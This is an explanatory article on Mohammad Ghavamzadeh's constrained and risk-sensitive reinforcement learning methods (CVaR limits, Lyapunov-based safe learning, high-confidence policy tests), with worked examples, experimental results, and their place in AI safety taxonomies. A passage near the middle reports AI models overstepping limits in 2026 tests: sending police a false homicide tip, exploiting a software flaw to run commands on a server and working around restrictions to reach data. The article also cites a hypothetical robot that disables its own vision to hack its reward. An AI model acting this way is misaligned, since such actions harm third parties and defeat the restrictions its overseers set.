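# Mohammad Ghavamzadeh's constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the problem of AI alignment

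## What do Ghavamzadeh's three kinds of safety method guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent may be a robot, a program that chooses advertisements or a language model in training. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh has worked in this field since his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (2005), including at the French computer science institute INRIA, Adobe, DeepMind, Facebook and Google. As of 2025, his homepage listed him as Senior Principal Scientist at Amazon AGI.

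Much of Ghavamzadeh's work concerns agents that must avoid harmful or dangerous things while seeking a high reward. With various co-authors, he developed limits on the worst outcomes, limits that hold while the agent is still learning, and statistical tests that a new way of acting has to pass before anyone uses it. Each kind of method comes with a proof, but the proofs establish quite different things. How far the methods help with alignment (the problem of making an AI system act as its users or designers intend) depends on what has been proved.

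### Reward, cost and the limit on cost

In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

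One way to discourage an unwanted event is to subtract something from the reward whenever it happens. But then someone has to decide how much reward a collision is worth, and it is hard to know in advance how many collisions a given price will lead to. The alternative is to score the unwanted events separately and limit their total. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does this with a second signal, the cost function, and a number $d$:

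$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total cost}] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. (Ghavamzadeh's papers often write the objective as a cost to minimise as well; a reward is then just a negative cost.)

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), which Ghavamzadeh co-wrote, uses a simple example in which an agent crosses a 25-by-25 grid towards a goal worth 1,000 and loses 1 for every move. The agent can pass through squares with obstacles, but each visit adds 1 to a separate cost, and in the normal setting the limit is five visits per episode.

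That is five on average. An agent that makes no visits in nineteen episodes and a hundred in the twentieth also meets the limit.

### A limit on the worst outcomes

Suppose policy A has a cost of 5 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 96% of episodes and 100 in the other 4%. B's mean cost is 4, so it is the better policy if only means matter. Whether it is sensible to prefer B on that basis depends on what a cost of 100 represents.

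Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, which at the 95% level is the worst 5%. For B, the worst 5% of episodes are the 4% that cost 100 plus another 1% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 400/5 = 80. A's CVaR is 5. A CVaR limit of 10 would allow A and rule out B.

Value at risk (VaR), a popular measure in finance, is only the threshold at which the worst 5% begins. For B that threshold is 0, and it would still be 0 if the rare cost were a million. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, give this blindness to losses beyond the threshold as one reason to prefer CVaR. They use a definition due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

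$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\right\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the total cost, $\alpha$ is the level (0.95 above), $\nu$ is a trial threshold, and $(Z-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. For B and any $\nu$ between 0 and 100, the expression comes to $\nu + 20 \times 0.04 \times (100-\nu)$, which is $80 + 0.2\nu$. The smallest value is 80, at $\nu = 0$, and the minimising $\nu$ is the VaR. (Textbook descriptions of CVaR as "the expected cost, given that the cost is at least the VaR" are fine for continuous distributions. For B that recipe would return 4, because every episode costs at least zero.)

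The 2014 paper minimises the mean of the total cost while keeping its CVaR below a limit. In effect it constrains the return itself, which suits an investor who wants a good average and cannot afford ruin. It has no separate constraint for harms that the objective doesn't count. The longer journal version, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), adds one by minimising one cost and limiting the CVaR of another. This is a CMDP whose constraint limits the tail average instead of the mean. The paper also considers limiting the probability that the second cost reaches a threshold, which fits cases with a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

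Both papers use a Lagrangian method, which adds the constraint to the objective as a penalty and adjusts the weight of the penalty along the way. Each round of the basic algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and then changes three things at once:

- The threshold $\nu$ goes up if more than 5% of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and down if fewer do. It settles where the worst 5% begins.
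- The policy moves in the direction that lowers the main cost plus the weighted excess of the constrained cost over $\nu$. Episodes below the threshold contribute nothing to the penalty part.
- The penalty weight rises while the estimated CVaR is above its limit and falls (never below zero) while it is under.

The steps shrink over time at different rates. The threshold moves fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty weight slowest, so the faster quantities can be treated as already settled when analysing the slower ones. Most of the convergence proof depends on these different rates. At the 95% level, only about one episode in twenty carries any information about the tail, and the estimates get noisy when episodes are long. The papers therefore add versions that update within an episode. The state in these versions includes the cost accumulated so far, because the best policy under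 a CVaR limit depends on it.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the policy converges to a locally optimal solution of the CVaR-constrained problem. It assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, suitable step sizes, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. Because the solution is only locally optimal, a quite different policy might be better. The guarantee applies only in the limit of infinitely many updates and does not bound what the agent does during training.

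### The 2023 correction

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), which Chow wrote without Ghavamzadeh, presented an algorithm for finding globally optimal CVaR policies, rather than only locally optimal ones. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards from the last step. CVaR doesn't break up step by step the way a mean does, so the algorithm adds the current risk level to the state. This level is the fraction of worst outcomes that counts from that point on. Several later papers adopted the idea.

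Hau, Delage and colleagues, including Ghavamzadeh, proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the program can fail to find the best value and the best policy, however finely one divides the risk levels.

A small made-up case shows how, using rewards, where higher is better. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. The second state always gives a reward of 2. In the first, the agent can take a sure 1 or a coin flip between 0 and 4. With the sure reward, half of all outcomes are 1 and half are 2, so the worst half averages 1. With the coin flip, a quarter are 0, a quarter are 4 and half are 2, so the worst half is the zeros plus an equal number of twos, which also averages 1. Randomising between the two actions gives 1 as well, so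 the right answer is 1, but the dynamic program returns 4/3.

The program searches over ways to divide the worst half between the two starting states and picks the best action for each division. If the worst half lies entirely in the first state, the sure reward is worth 1 and the coin flip 2, so the program picks the coin flip. If the division is even, the coin flip is worth 1 and the sure reward 1.5, so it picks the sure reward. A real agent has to settle on one way of acting before anyone works out where its worst outcomes fall. The error is to assume that a maximum and a minimum can be exchanged without changing the result.

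When the policy is fixed there is no such exchange, and the same decomposition gives the correct CVaR. Hau and colleagues suspect this is why the mistake lasted so long. They list several affected successors and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They also found that a similar dynamic program for a related measure, entropic value at risk, fails even for a fixed policy, while a version for plain VaR is correct. Methods that add the accumulated reward, rather than the risk level, to the state avoid the problem. Hau and colleagues include both of Ghavamzadeh's CVaR papers among these, so the papers' original claim, which was only of a local optimum, is still valid.

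### A limit that holds during learning

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty in response to violations, so some violations are part of how it works. In the Lyapunov paper, Chow and colleagues object that the resulting policy is safe only asymptotically. They wanted every policy the agent tries during training to respect the limit.

The trouble is that total cost belongs to a whole episode, while the agent chooses one action at a time. To get from one to the other they borrowed Lyapunov functions from control theory, where engineers use them to track the energy that a system gives off as it settles down. Here a Lyapunov function $L$ assigns a number to each state, and one can read $L(x)$ as the budget for all cost from state $x$ to the end of the episode. It is zero at the end and at most $d$ at the start. At every state $x$ before the end, a policy has to satisfy

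$$\text{cost at } x + \mathbb{E}[L(\text{next state})] \le L(x).$$

Any policy that does so keeps its expected total cost within the limit. The budget at the start covers the first step's cost plus the expected budget at the second state. That second budget covers the second step's cost plus the expected budget at the third, and so on until the episode ends and the budget is zero. The expected total cost is therefore at most $L(\text{start})$, which is at most $d$.

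$L$ is built from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and the baseline has an expected cost of 3 and an expected length of 20 steps. This leaves 2 units unused, and the simplest choice is to spread them evenly, which gives 0.1 of extra cost per step. $L(x)$ is then the baseline's expected cost from $x$ onward, plus 0.1 times its expected number of remaining steps. At the start, that is 3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5, exactly the limit.

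At a cost-free state halfway along, the baseline's expected remaining cost is 1, over 10 more steps, and the budget is 2. The baseline's own next states have an average budget of 1.9, but a new policy may move to states with an average budget of up to 2. At each state, the new policy may therefore do worse than the baseline by at most 0.1, with future consequences measured by $L$. The limit on total cost still holds if the new policy takes far more than 20 steps, because a state from which the baseline would need longer to finish has a higher $L$, and moving there uses up the allowance.

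The algorithm picks the policy with the best return among those that meet these conditions, makes it the new baseline, recomputes $L$ and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that if the current policy meets the limit, the next one does too, and that the main objective never gets worse. The proof requires an acceptable starting policy (one candidate is the policy that minimises the cost and ignores the reward), episodes of bounded length, and exact values for the expected costs and lengths. The algorithm may not find the best policy, because the allowed set is guaranteed to contain an optimal one only if the baseline is already close enough to it, which is hard to check without knowing the optimum. The limit is also still on the mean, so policy B from the earlier example is acceptable under a limit of 5.

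For large problems nobody can compute those values exactly, so the paper uses neural networks to estimate them. One network estimates the remaining cost, another estimates the remaining number of steps, and their estimates set the allowance. Suppose the first network puts the baseline's cost at 2 when it is really 3. The allowance becomes 3/20 = 0.15 per step, the true budget at the start is 3 + 20 × 0.15 = 6, and a policy can pass every check while exceeding the limit of 5. A further network then imitates the computed policy on a sample of states, and the imitation is not guaranteed to satisfy the condition exactly. The paper therefore claims only that this version resembles the exact algorithm in staying safe during training if the approximation errors are low.

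### Testing a policy on logged data

A company that already runs an acceptable policy has a different concern. It wants to know whether a proposed replacement is any good without trying it on customers, and it has only a log of episodes from the old policy to go on.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, start from a standard device, importance weighting. Each logged episode counts in proportion to how much more (or less) likely the new policy would have been to produce it:

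$$\text{weighted return} = \text{return} \times \prod_{t} \frac{\text{probability of action } t \text{ under the new policy}}{\text{probability of action } t \text{ under the old policy}}.$$

If the old policy chose an advertisement with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.9, that step multiplies the return by 1.8. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return if the old policy could have taken any action that the new one might take.

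The products get out of hand quickly, though. Twenty such steps in a row give a weight of about 127,000. In one standard test problem the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, while the average was 0.19, and a textbook confidence bound, which scales with the largest possible value, put the expected return at no less than minus 5.8 million. (The true value has to lie between 0 and 1.)

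The remedy is to cap every weighted return at some value $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one. With $n$ independent episodes, capped mean $\bar{Y}$ and capped sample variance $V$, the expected return is at least

$$\bar{Y} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A low cap throws away real return and a high cap inflates the second term, so the method picks $c$ on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. In the test problem this gave 0.154.

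If the old policy never takes some action that the new policy would take, the log contains no data about that action. The bound still holds, because Thomas and colleagues rescale returns so that none is negative. The missing episodes then count as zero, which can only lower the estimate.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a bound of this kind to decide whether to accept a new policy. The user sets a minimum performance, typically that of the current policy, and a tolerated error probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one promising candidate and tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate if the lower bound reaches the minimum, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Keeping the test data separate matters because every extra policy tested on the same data adds another chance of a false pass, so with two candidates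 the error probability can be as high as $2\delta$.

The method guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose performance is below the minimum is at most $\delta$. An algorithm that never returned a policy would also satisfy this guarantee, because it covers only bad changes. Performance means expected return, so $\delta$ limits the probability of being wrong about an average, not how often episodes go badly. If the only signal is the cost from the CVaR example, policy B is better than policy A by this standard, and with enough data the test would approve the switch.

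The proof assumes that the same unchanging process generates past and future rewards and transitions. Thomas and colleagues say that the guarantee is only approximate when this assumption fails, and it does fail in advertising, their own application. They also offer two tighter bounds that need less data, one from the t-test and one from bootstrapping (resampling the data to estimate the spread of the mean). These bounds rely on approximations that can let the error rate exceed $\delta$, and the paper calls the resulting algorithms "semi-safe".

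Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. The paper's incremental algorithm proposes one policy after another, each with an error probability of at most $\delta$. Over $k$ rounds, the chance of at least one bad policy is at most $k\delta$, according to Thomas (2017), *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, which corrects the original bound of $2\delta$. Ten rounds at 5% therefore allow up to 50%, compared with 10% under the original bound. The true chance may be lower, because the corrected bound is crude. The version that the 2015 paper recommends in practice also reuses old test data in later rounds, after that data has influenced which candidates are proposed. The paper describes the resulting bias as small, but the strict guarantee for that version holds only until the first change of policy.

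## Which AI safety problem do these methods address?

Two early papers that list research problems in AI safety cite Ghavamzadeh's work under safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without causing serious harm. Most of the other problems on the two lists concern the objective, which his methods take as given.

### Three sources of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong, with an office-cleaning robot as the running example.

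One source of AI safety problems is a wrong objective. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster and its objective doesn't mention vases (a side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no messes, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). Perfect learning and unlimited data would not help, because the robot would still be maximising the wrong objective.

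Another source is an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. It could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every item and may extrapolate badly from the few answers it gets.

The last source of harm is the learning process. The objective is correct, but the system has too little data, poor data or a model that is too simple. One problem of this kind is safe exploration. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Another is distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in, as when an office-cleaning robot is used on a factory floor.

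Ghavamzadeh's methods take the designers' reward and any cost function as given and address what can go wrong while an agent learns or changes its policy, so they belong with the problems of the learning process. The distinction between these problems and side effects isn't perfectly sharp, though. Amodei and colleagues suggest, as one remedy for side effects, starting from a policy known to be safe but not very good and improving it. The Lyapunov method starts the same way.

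### What the 2016 paper cites

The direct link is one paper, the 2015 evaluation paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, which Amodei and colleagues cite twice in their section on safe exploration. In discussing risk-sensitive criteria, they credit it with "a policy update that is good with high probability". In discussing bounded exploration, which lets an agent explore freely within limits known to be safe, they cite it for defining safety as a small probability of a huge negative reward.

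The paper computes a lower bound on a policy's expected return, so neither description fits it very well. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), which works on the same problem, defines high-confidence evaluation the same way. The companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, goes from a bound to an update, so the first citation probably belongs there.

The description of safety as a small probability of disaster doesn't match the paper either, because its error probability applies to an average, not to single episodes. The closest match in Ghavamzadeh's work is the probability limit in the longer CVaR paper.

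For CVaR, Amodei and colleagues cite Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), not Chow and Ghavamzadeh, and the Lyapunov paper didn't exist yet. So their 2016 paper linked only one of the three kinds of method to AI safety, and somewhat loosely.

Later work supports the link, however. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) builds on the high-confidence bounds of Thomas and colleagues for this purpose, in problems where each decision is a single step. Its algorithm explores by deploying new models and is proven to do so safely.

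Of the approaches that Amodei and colleagues list, the Lyapunov method is closest to "trusted policy oversight", where an agent may take only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, a helicopter may dive towards the ground if the trusted policy can still pull out in time. The Lyapunov condition is a graded version of this rule, with a limit on expected cost in place of a yes-or-no answer about recovery.

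### Can designers list every failure?

Many real projects avoid dangerous exploration by hard-coding safeguards. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and spins the propellers to gain height whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. They accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. But they think hard-coding against every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

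This argument applies only partly to a hand-written cost function. The helicopter routine has to recognise the danger and also contain the right response. With a cost function, the designers only have to assign a cost to crashing, and the agent learns how to avoid it. The cost applies however the crash happens, so it covers ways of crashing that nobody thought of.

The designer still has to specify each harm, such as a crash, as a cost. A cost on blackouts penalises every way of causing a blackout, but it doesn't penalise wearing out a transformer without causing one. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about side effects. Designers can always penalise breaking a vase, but there may be a great many other side effects to list. High-confidence tests don't require a list of failures, but they measure only the return, so they miss any harm that leaves it unchanged.

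A list of prohibitions can leave out a harmful action, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The AI developer Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A false homicide tip is arguably destructive, but then the rule depends on how the model interprets that word.

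Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This restriction amounts to a crude form of bounded exploration.

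These cases resemble unsafe exploration in that the problems arose during testing and internal use, not in a product customers were using. Anthropic did not test constrained reinforcement learning, and it wrote its instructions as sentences rather than as a cost function with a limit. The report therefore contains no evidence about how Ghavamzadeh's methods would have performed.

### Where the methods fall in the 2015 survey

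Reinforcement learning researchers had their own map of the area. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They sort the changes to the optimisation criterion into four groups:

- Worst-case criteria maximise the return in the worst case, either over what chance might bring or over plausible models of the environment. They can make an agent far too pessimistic.
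- Risk-sensitive criteria have a parameter that sets how heavily risk counts against return. A common form is expected return minus $\beta$ times the risk, where the risk might be the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state.
- Constrained criteria maximise expected return subject to limits on other quantities.
- Other criteria come mostly from finance, and include value at risk.

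Methods that change exploration keep the same objective. They give the agent outside knowledge (a good starting point, demonstrations, advice from a teacher) or use a risk measure to steer it away from some actions.

None of Ghavamzadeh's papers appears in the survey's overview table or reference list. García and Fernández submitted the survey in December 2013, before any of the papers described above had come out, so little can be inferred from their absence. His methods can therefore be placed in the scheme only in retrospect, and none of them fits neatly.

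The CVaR papers belong with the constrained criteria in form, because they keep a CVaR below a limit. Their risk measure puts them in the "other" group, where the survey mentions CVaR only for an algorithm that had worked on a problem with 14 states. They are also close to the risk-sensitive group. If the penalty weight in the Lagrangian method is fixed, the objective is the average cost plus a constant times the CVaR, which is the $\beta$ formula with costs in place of returns. The Lagrangian method adds a rule for adjusting $\beta$ until the limit holds.

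The Lyapunov method is the clearest case of a constrained criterion, since it solves a CMDP. But it also restricts which policies the agent may try while learning, and it needs an acceptable baseline policy to start from, which is a kind of outside knowledge that the survey classifies under exploration. García and Fernández argue that without such knowledge, an agent in a high-risk environment can't avoid all undesirable situations, because a random explorer has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. The Lyapunov method uses the baseline policy to avoid this problem.

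High-confidence tests are the hardest to place. The closest match is a variant of the constrained criterion that allows a small chance of violation:

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \alpha\big) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $R$ is the return, $\alpha$ the minimum acceptable average and $\epsilon$ the tolerated probability of falling short. The survey recommends a minimum on expected return for cases where one already knows a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it, which is just the situation of Thomas and colleagues. In this formula, however, the expected return is itself a random variable. For Thomas and colleagues it is a fixed number that nobody knows, and the randomness is in the log of episodes used to estimate it. Their test also leaves exploration alone and comes after a candidate policy has been found. It still counts as safe reinforcement learning on the survey's definition, which covers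 deployment as well as learning.

García and Fernández point out that the threshold in a constrained criterion is hard to choose, and that a bad choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive. This problem applies to all of Ghavamzadeh's methods, and some require setting more than one such number. A CVaR constraint, for example, needs a level as well as a limit.

They also object that constraints don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The Lyapunov method partly addresses this because its limit holds during training, but a limit on the average can still allow a single fatal episode.

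Their last objection is that these methods define risk by whether the return or its variance crosses a threshold, which they consider unsuitable for most risky domains. In their example grid, the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the episode. The return of a policy that heads straight for the error states has no more variance than that of a policy that heads for the goal. A CMDP avoids this problem by scoring error states separately, but a CVaR limit on the return may not. If the goal-seeking policy ends in an error state in at least 5% of episodes, its worst 5% of returns are all zero, the same as for the policy that heads for the error states.

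### Specification and robustness

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) divides safety problems into specification problems and robustness problems. It presents a set of small grid environments, built at DeepMind, each with a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent does what the designers want. An environment poses a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ. Side effects and reward gaming (the paper's name for reward hacking) are specification problems, while safe exploration and distributional shift are robustness problems.

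Leike and colleagues test safe exploration with a robot that must cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which would break it. The robot receives its distance from the nearest water as a side signal and has to keep that distance above zero, even while learning. They tried two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, neither of which had any way to use the side signal. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times.

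This requirement is stricter than an ordinary limit on average cost. A CMDP can express it by assigning a cost of 1 to each step into the water and setting the limit to zero, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are (almost) always zero. The exact Lyapunov method would then need a baseline policy that never enters the water, and it would allow only moves to squares from which that baseline would never enter it.

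Leike and colleagues cite two of Ghavamzadeh's papers among possible approaches. They cite *High Confidence Policy Improvement* for building a side constraint into the optimisation, although its constraint is a minimum return, not a separate safety signal. They cite a 2016 paper he wrote with Petrik and Chow, on safely improving a baseline policy, for the idea of staying close to what human demonstrations cover. They add that they had seen little such work combined with deep reinforcement learning. The Lyapunov paper, which uses neural networks, appeared a year later.

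Leike and colleagues also suggest that specification problems should have higher priority than robustness problems. An agent usually collects more reward as it becomes more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems by itself. It has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it seems for safe exploration, because an incentive that works only through experience comes too late when a single failure is irreversible. The island agents did correct themselves, but only after more than 100 accidents each, and a real robot would have broken at the first. A limit that applies during learning can address this problem. The second half applies to constrained methods as much as to ordinary ones, because an agent in a CMDP has no incentive to respect a limit that nobody wrote down, just as it has none to correct a faulty reward.

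## How well do these methods respect their limits in tests?

An agent can break a limit while it is still learning or when it uses its finished policy. Ghavamzadeh and his co-authors measured only finished policies in their CVaR experiments, but in their Lyapunov experiments they also measured the agent's behavior during learning. A high-confidence test has no cost limit to break, so the relevant measure is how often it accepts a policy it should have rejected.

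### The CVaR methods on a buying problem

Chow and Ghavamzadeh tested their CVaR algorithms on a problem in which a buyer must decide when to buy. At each step the price moves up or down by a fixed factor, and the buyer either accepts it or pays a small fee to wait. A buyer who waits may get a bargain or face a run of price rises. They compared ordinary algorithms, which minimise the average cost, with versions that also limit the CVaR. The policy-gradient algorithms learn from batches of episodes, and the actor-critic algorithms also learn within an episode.

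| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR | Episodes at or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.878 | 2.086 | 5.8% |
| Policy gradient with CVaR limit | 1.113 | 1.762 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic | 1.196 | 2.648 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit, all updates within the episode | 1.203 | 2.387 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit, some updates at the end | 1.217 | 2.389 | 2.6% |

With policy gradient, the CVaR limit lowered the cost of the worst outcomes by about 16% and raised the average cost by 27%. With actor-critic, it lowered the cost of the worst outcomes by about 10% with almost no increase in the average. One actor-critic version reached the limit slightly more often than its ordinary counterpart. The difference is tiny and may be due to chance, but even a real difference would be consistent with a lower CVaR, which doesn't require fewer episodes to exceed a given cost.

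A method can lower the CVaR and still leave it above the limit, though. Under ordinary policy gradient, 5.8% of episodes reached the limit, so all of the worst 5% did. If CVaR here means the average of the worst 5%, as it does in a later version of the experiment, the limit can't be higher than ordinary policy gradient's CVaR of 2.086. Both actor-critic versions would then have finished above the limit, with a CVaR of about 2.39.

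The later version set the limit at 3, and the algorithms with a CVaR limit kept the CVaR well below it. Policy gradient lowered the CVaR from 4.46 to 2.00, a third below the limit, but raised the mean cost from 1.18 to 2.00. An algorithm that finds only a local optimum can meet the limit this way, at a higher mean cost than necessary. One actor-critic algorithm limited only the probability of reaching 3, and its costs in the worst 5% of cases still averaged 4.01.

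### How often the high-confidence bounds are wrong

Thomas and colleagues checked their bounds on artificial data whose true mean they knew. They drew between 20 and 2,000 numbers from a distribution with a long upper tail, similar to that of weighted returns, and computed a 95% lower bound on the mean. They did this 100,000 times for each sample size. A 95% bound can be too high in up to 5% of trials, or 5,000 per sample size, but the strict bound was never too high. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% with larger ones, while the error rate of bootstrapping stayed near 5% throughout.

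A bound that is never wrong is also lower than it needs to be, so a test that relies on it rejects some good policies. The bound of 0.154 mentioned earlier comes from 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The new policy's estimated return was 0.191. If the current policy had a return of 0.16, the test would reject the new one because its bound is below 0.16, even though the new policy is probably about a fifth better.

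But the alternatives were worse. Thomas and colleagues report that Anderson's inequality, an older bound that works only if all the data come from a single policy, gave 0.055. The bound their method builds on gave -129,703 without the cap on weighted returns. The best cap was around 100, and the largest weighted return that occurred was about 316, so the cap discarded very little.

In the advertising application that Thomas and colleagues studied, useful data are scarce because clicks are rare. They trained a simulator on records from a large company's website, and an agent that chose between two classes of advertisement at random got a click on only 0.38% of steps. Episodes last at most 20 steps, so most contain no click. The group's improvement algorithms also tend to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. Conservative policy iteration, an earlier method that guarantees steady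 improvement, needed far more still. On a small grid, it did not change its policy even once in the number of episodes their plots covered.

The artificial data came from a distribution that never changed, so the error rates don't measure what happens when customers change their behaviour. Thomas and colleagues mention that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

### The Lyapunov method on a grid

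In some of the 2018 grid experiments, the algorithm is given the map and the 5% chance that a move doesn't go as intended, so it can compute expected costs exactly and the proof applies. Chow and colleagues varied the share of squares with obstacles from zero to half and averaged the results over 20 trials. The exact Lyapunov algorithm stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and got good returns.

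The Lagrangian method had close to the best return in most settings, but its solutions began to break the limit as the number of obstacles grew, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Some more cautious methods, which replace the limit with a stricter one that is easier to enforce, were always safe but hardly improved on their starting policy. Linear programming finds the true optimum, but on a 60-by-60 grid it took over 9,500 seconds, compared with roughly 1,500 for the Lyapunov algorithm.

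In the other grid experiments, the agent learned from experience, using neural networks that took either its position or an image of the map as input. Chow and colleagues made the task harder by starting from a randomised policy, which might not meet the limit, although the proof requires a starting policy that does. They found that once an agent reached a safe policy, all its later policies were safe too. The result is encouraging because the networks only approximate the quantities in the proof. But it doesn't cover violations before the first safe policy, which a starting policy that meets the limit is supposed to prevent.

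The Lagrangian agents broke the limit more often during training and often had lower returns, even after an extensive search for a good penalty weight. In one setting, with a limit of five visits and the agent's position as input, the method could not keep the agent safe throughout training.

### Continuous control and a real robot

The 2018 algorithms choose from a short list of actions, which doesn't suit a motor that can run at any speed. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method in two ways. One adjusts the policy's parameters at each update so that the Lyapunov condition holds on average over sampled states. The other changes each action only as much as needed to meet the condition in the current state. Both use neural-network estimates of future cost and treat curved functions as straight lines near the current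 policy, so safety is again only approximate.

They tried both on simulated robots. One had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, another had to circle inside a safe zone, and others had to collect objects without touching bombs. The Lyapunov agents exceeded the cost limit at first, but soon brought their costs below it and held them there. The costs of the Lagrangian agents tended to "jiggle around" the limit. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting parameters.

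The main comparison was with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm. At each update, CPO computes the best small change to the policy that should keep the cost within the limit. Chow and colleagues tested a simplified version that omits CPO's search for a safe step size and is identical to one of their own parameter-adjusting algorithms. Their results therefore show that correcting actions often works better than this simplified version, but they don't show how it compares with CPO itself.

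A navigation task was harder. The robot has to reach a goal it can't see, using distance sensors, without ramming anything. Each collision adds to a total according to the robot's speed, so brushing against a wall adds little, and the limit on the total is 100. Every method finished training above the limit, including the Lyapunov methods. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness in the task and a limit that was too conservative. The last is a weak excuse, because people most want a guarantee when limits are strict.

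The Lyapunov agents reached the goal within their collision limit more often than the Lagrangian and unconstrained agents. They also did so in a much larger simulated building, although every method did worse as the goals got farther away.

Chow and colleagues then put an action-correcting policy on a real Fetch robot, a wheeled research machine, which drove 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot avoided the obstacles, and several times it stayed still when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it hadn't done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in a real building, but no other method was tested for comparison, and 500 metres is too short to reveal rare failures.

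### Safety Gym

The developers of these methods ran all the tests above on tasks they had chosen themselves. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a common set of tests built at OpenAI, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three simulated robots (a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged walker), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't just memorise a safe route.

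Each environment is a CMDP. The agent earns reward for progress on the task, and each step with an unsafe contact, such as entering a danger zone or knocking a vase, counts as 1 toward the limit. In the published comparison, the limit was an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm in each environment with three random seeds.

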